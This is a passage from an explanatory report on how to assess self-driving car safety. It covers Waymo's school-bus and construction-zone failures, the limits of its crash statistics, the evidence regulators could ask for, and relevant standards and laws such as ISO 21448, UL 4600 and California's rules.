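In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software to try to repair its cars' behaviour around stopped school buses. That month, the Austin school district also gathered buses so that Waymo could record their lights and stop arms. The district reported further illegal passes in January 2026.

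One of the January cases points to a problem other than failed retraining. In the event of 12 January described earlier, the car stopped for the bus, asked a remote assistant, received the wrong answer and drove on. More images of school buses might have made the car confident enough not to ask, but they could not have corrected the assistant's answer.

A staged session also provides limited data, because it shows a few buses in one place and one kind of light. It leaves out much of what makes real encounters difficult, such as a bus half hidden by traffic or other drivers passing it. The recordings can be useful for training, but the test should use buses on ordinary streets.

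### Waymo's crash statistics

Waymo's defenders can point to its overall safety record. Sataua (2026) contrasts that record with the California order in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Knutsson reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* that, by the company's figures, its cars drove 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025 and had 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Potter gives a more recent claim of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

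These large reductions over a large distance matter to anyone deciding whether robotaxis should operate at all, because a car that sometimes enters a closed lane could still hurt fewer people overall than the drivers it replaces. But the statistics count crashes, so they omit cases where a car drives past roadworkers without hitting anyone. The data, which covers 170.7 million miles, also ends only a month or so after Waymo opened freeways to the public.

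A crash rate averaged over all miles can hide a serious weakness in work zones. Suppose work zones make up 0.1% of the distance driven, and the cars have 20 times as many serious crashes as human drivers there but 92% fewer everywhere else. If human drivers crash at the same rate in both places, the overall reduction is still 90%. Nobody has shown that Waymo's cars are this dangerous in work zones, but the headline figure alone can't rule it out.

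### What to ask a developer for

Regulators, cities and buyers need more detailed evidence than a crash rate. The table lists four kinds that would expose most of the failures described so far.

| Evidence | What it should contain | What is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How common each attribute is in the data and in the place of use, with the number of examples | A total number of miles or images |
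| Miss rates | Misses and independent encounters for each attribute, with an upper bound | One average score |
| Monitor results | Errors caught in time to stop, on colours and layouts kept out of tuning, with false alarms per hour | An AUROC from a public benchmark |
| Surprises in service | Each new kind of hazard, the miles driven, the repair made and any recurrence | A list of crashes |

The comparison in the first row needs a sample from the streets where the car will drive. Suppose 150 of every 10,000 people there wear high-visibility clothing, but only 5 of every 10,000 in the training data do, so the data under-represent them by a factor of 30. Even training data that match the street may contain too few examples. If only 2 in 10,000 people wear such clothing, a representative set of 100,000 people contains 20 of them, which is probably too few to train on and certainly too few to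 test on. The developer should over-represent rare, dangerous cases on purpose and explain how.

The last row is the most direct check on repairs because it shows whether a hazard came back after the developer reported it fixed. It should also record how the company learned of each event. If passengers' videos show entries into closed roads that were not flagged in the company's logs, the company probably missed others that nobody filmed.

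An assessor could ask Waymo to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 freeway construction closures. Waymo would need about 3,000 independent closures without an entry. It could collect these in tests with specialists on board, as long as it counts as an entry every closure the car would have entered without the specialist. At an assumed 50 different closures a night, this would take about 60 nights.

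Such a test has to separate what the car perceives from what the operator tells it. If Waymo's staff have already marked a closure on the map, the car may avoid it without recognising any cones. That improves safety, but it doesn't show that the car can detect a closure that a road crew set up ten minutes ago. The assessor should ask for separate results for marked and unmarked closures.

### What the standards ask for

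Published standards cover most of this evidence, but they leave the numbers largely to the developer. Three of them bear directly on unfamiliar input:

- **ISO 21448 (2022)** deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's performance is inadequate. It calls the circumstances that set off such a failure a triggering condition, and a yellow vest could be one. Developers have to look for these conditions, test the known hazardous scenarios, and show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. They also have to keep watching for new ones after release.
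- **UL 4600**, whose principal author was Koopman, requires a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim about safety. Developers choose measurements that would reveal a false claim and track them in service. For the claim "the car detects workers in all common clothing", one such measurement would be the miss rate by colour. An independent assessor reviews the case.
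- **ISO/PAS 8800 (2024)** applies to AI in road vehicles and has the most to offer on training data. It treats a data set as something with its own safety requirements, which the developer has to specify, check and maintain as conditions change. It is a publicly available specification, a less settled kind of document than a full ISO standard.

None of the three sets a maximum miss rate for workers in yellow or a minimum number of examples. A developer could follow the process and still set a weak target, so an assessor has to see the targets and results as well as a statement of compliance.

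### What the law requires

The 2026 UN rules on automated driving combine a safety case with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service. The in-service monitoring and reporting matters most for repairs, because authorities would learn of failures that testing missed. The rules bind manufacturers only in countries that apply them, and they too leave much of the detail on individual hazards to the safety case.

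California already requires a structured safety case under rules it approved in April 2026. For light vehicles, the state's DMV also requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, first with a safety driver and then without. That is not much testing for rare hazards, because by the rule of three used earlier, 50,000 miles without a particular failure shows only that the failure happens less than about once every 17,000 miles.

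Companies must also report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. A car that drives smoothly through a construction zone might not trigger any of these reports. Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car commits a moving violation, which provides another record, but only if an officer is there to see it. The DMV can also limit where a fleet operates, how fast and in what weather, so it can respond to a specific weakness without taking every car off the road.

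Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires ordinary new cars in the US to brake automatically for pedestrians by day and by night. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, and a carmakers' trade group challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The rule's tests use standard dummies, so a car could pass them and still fail to brake for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips, as the IIHS test suggests.
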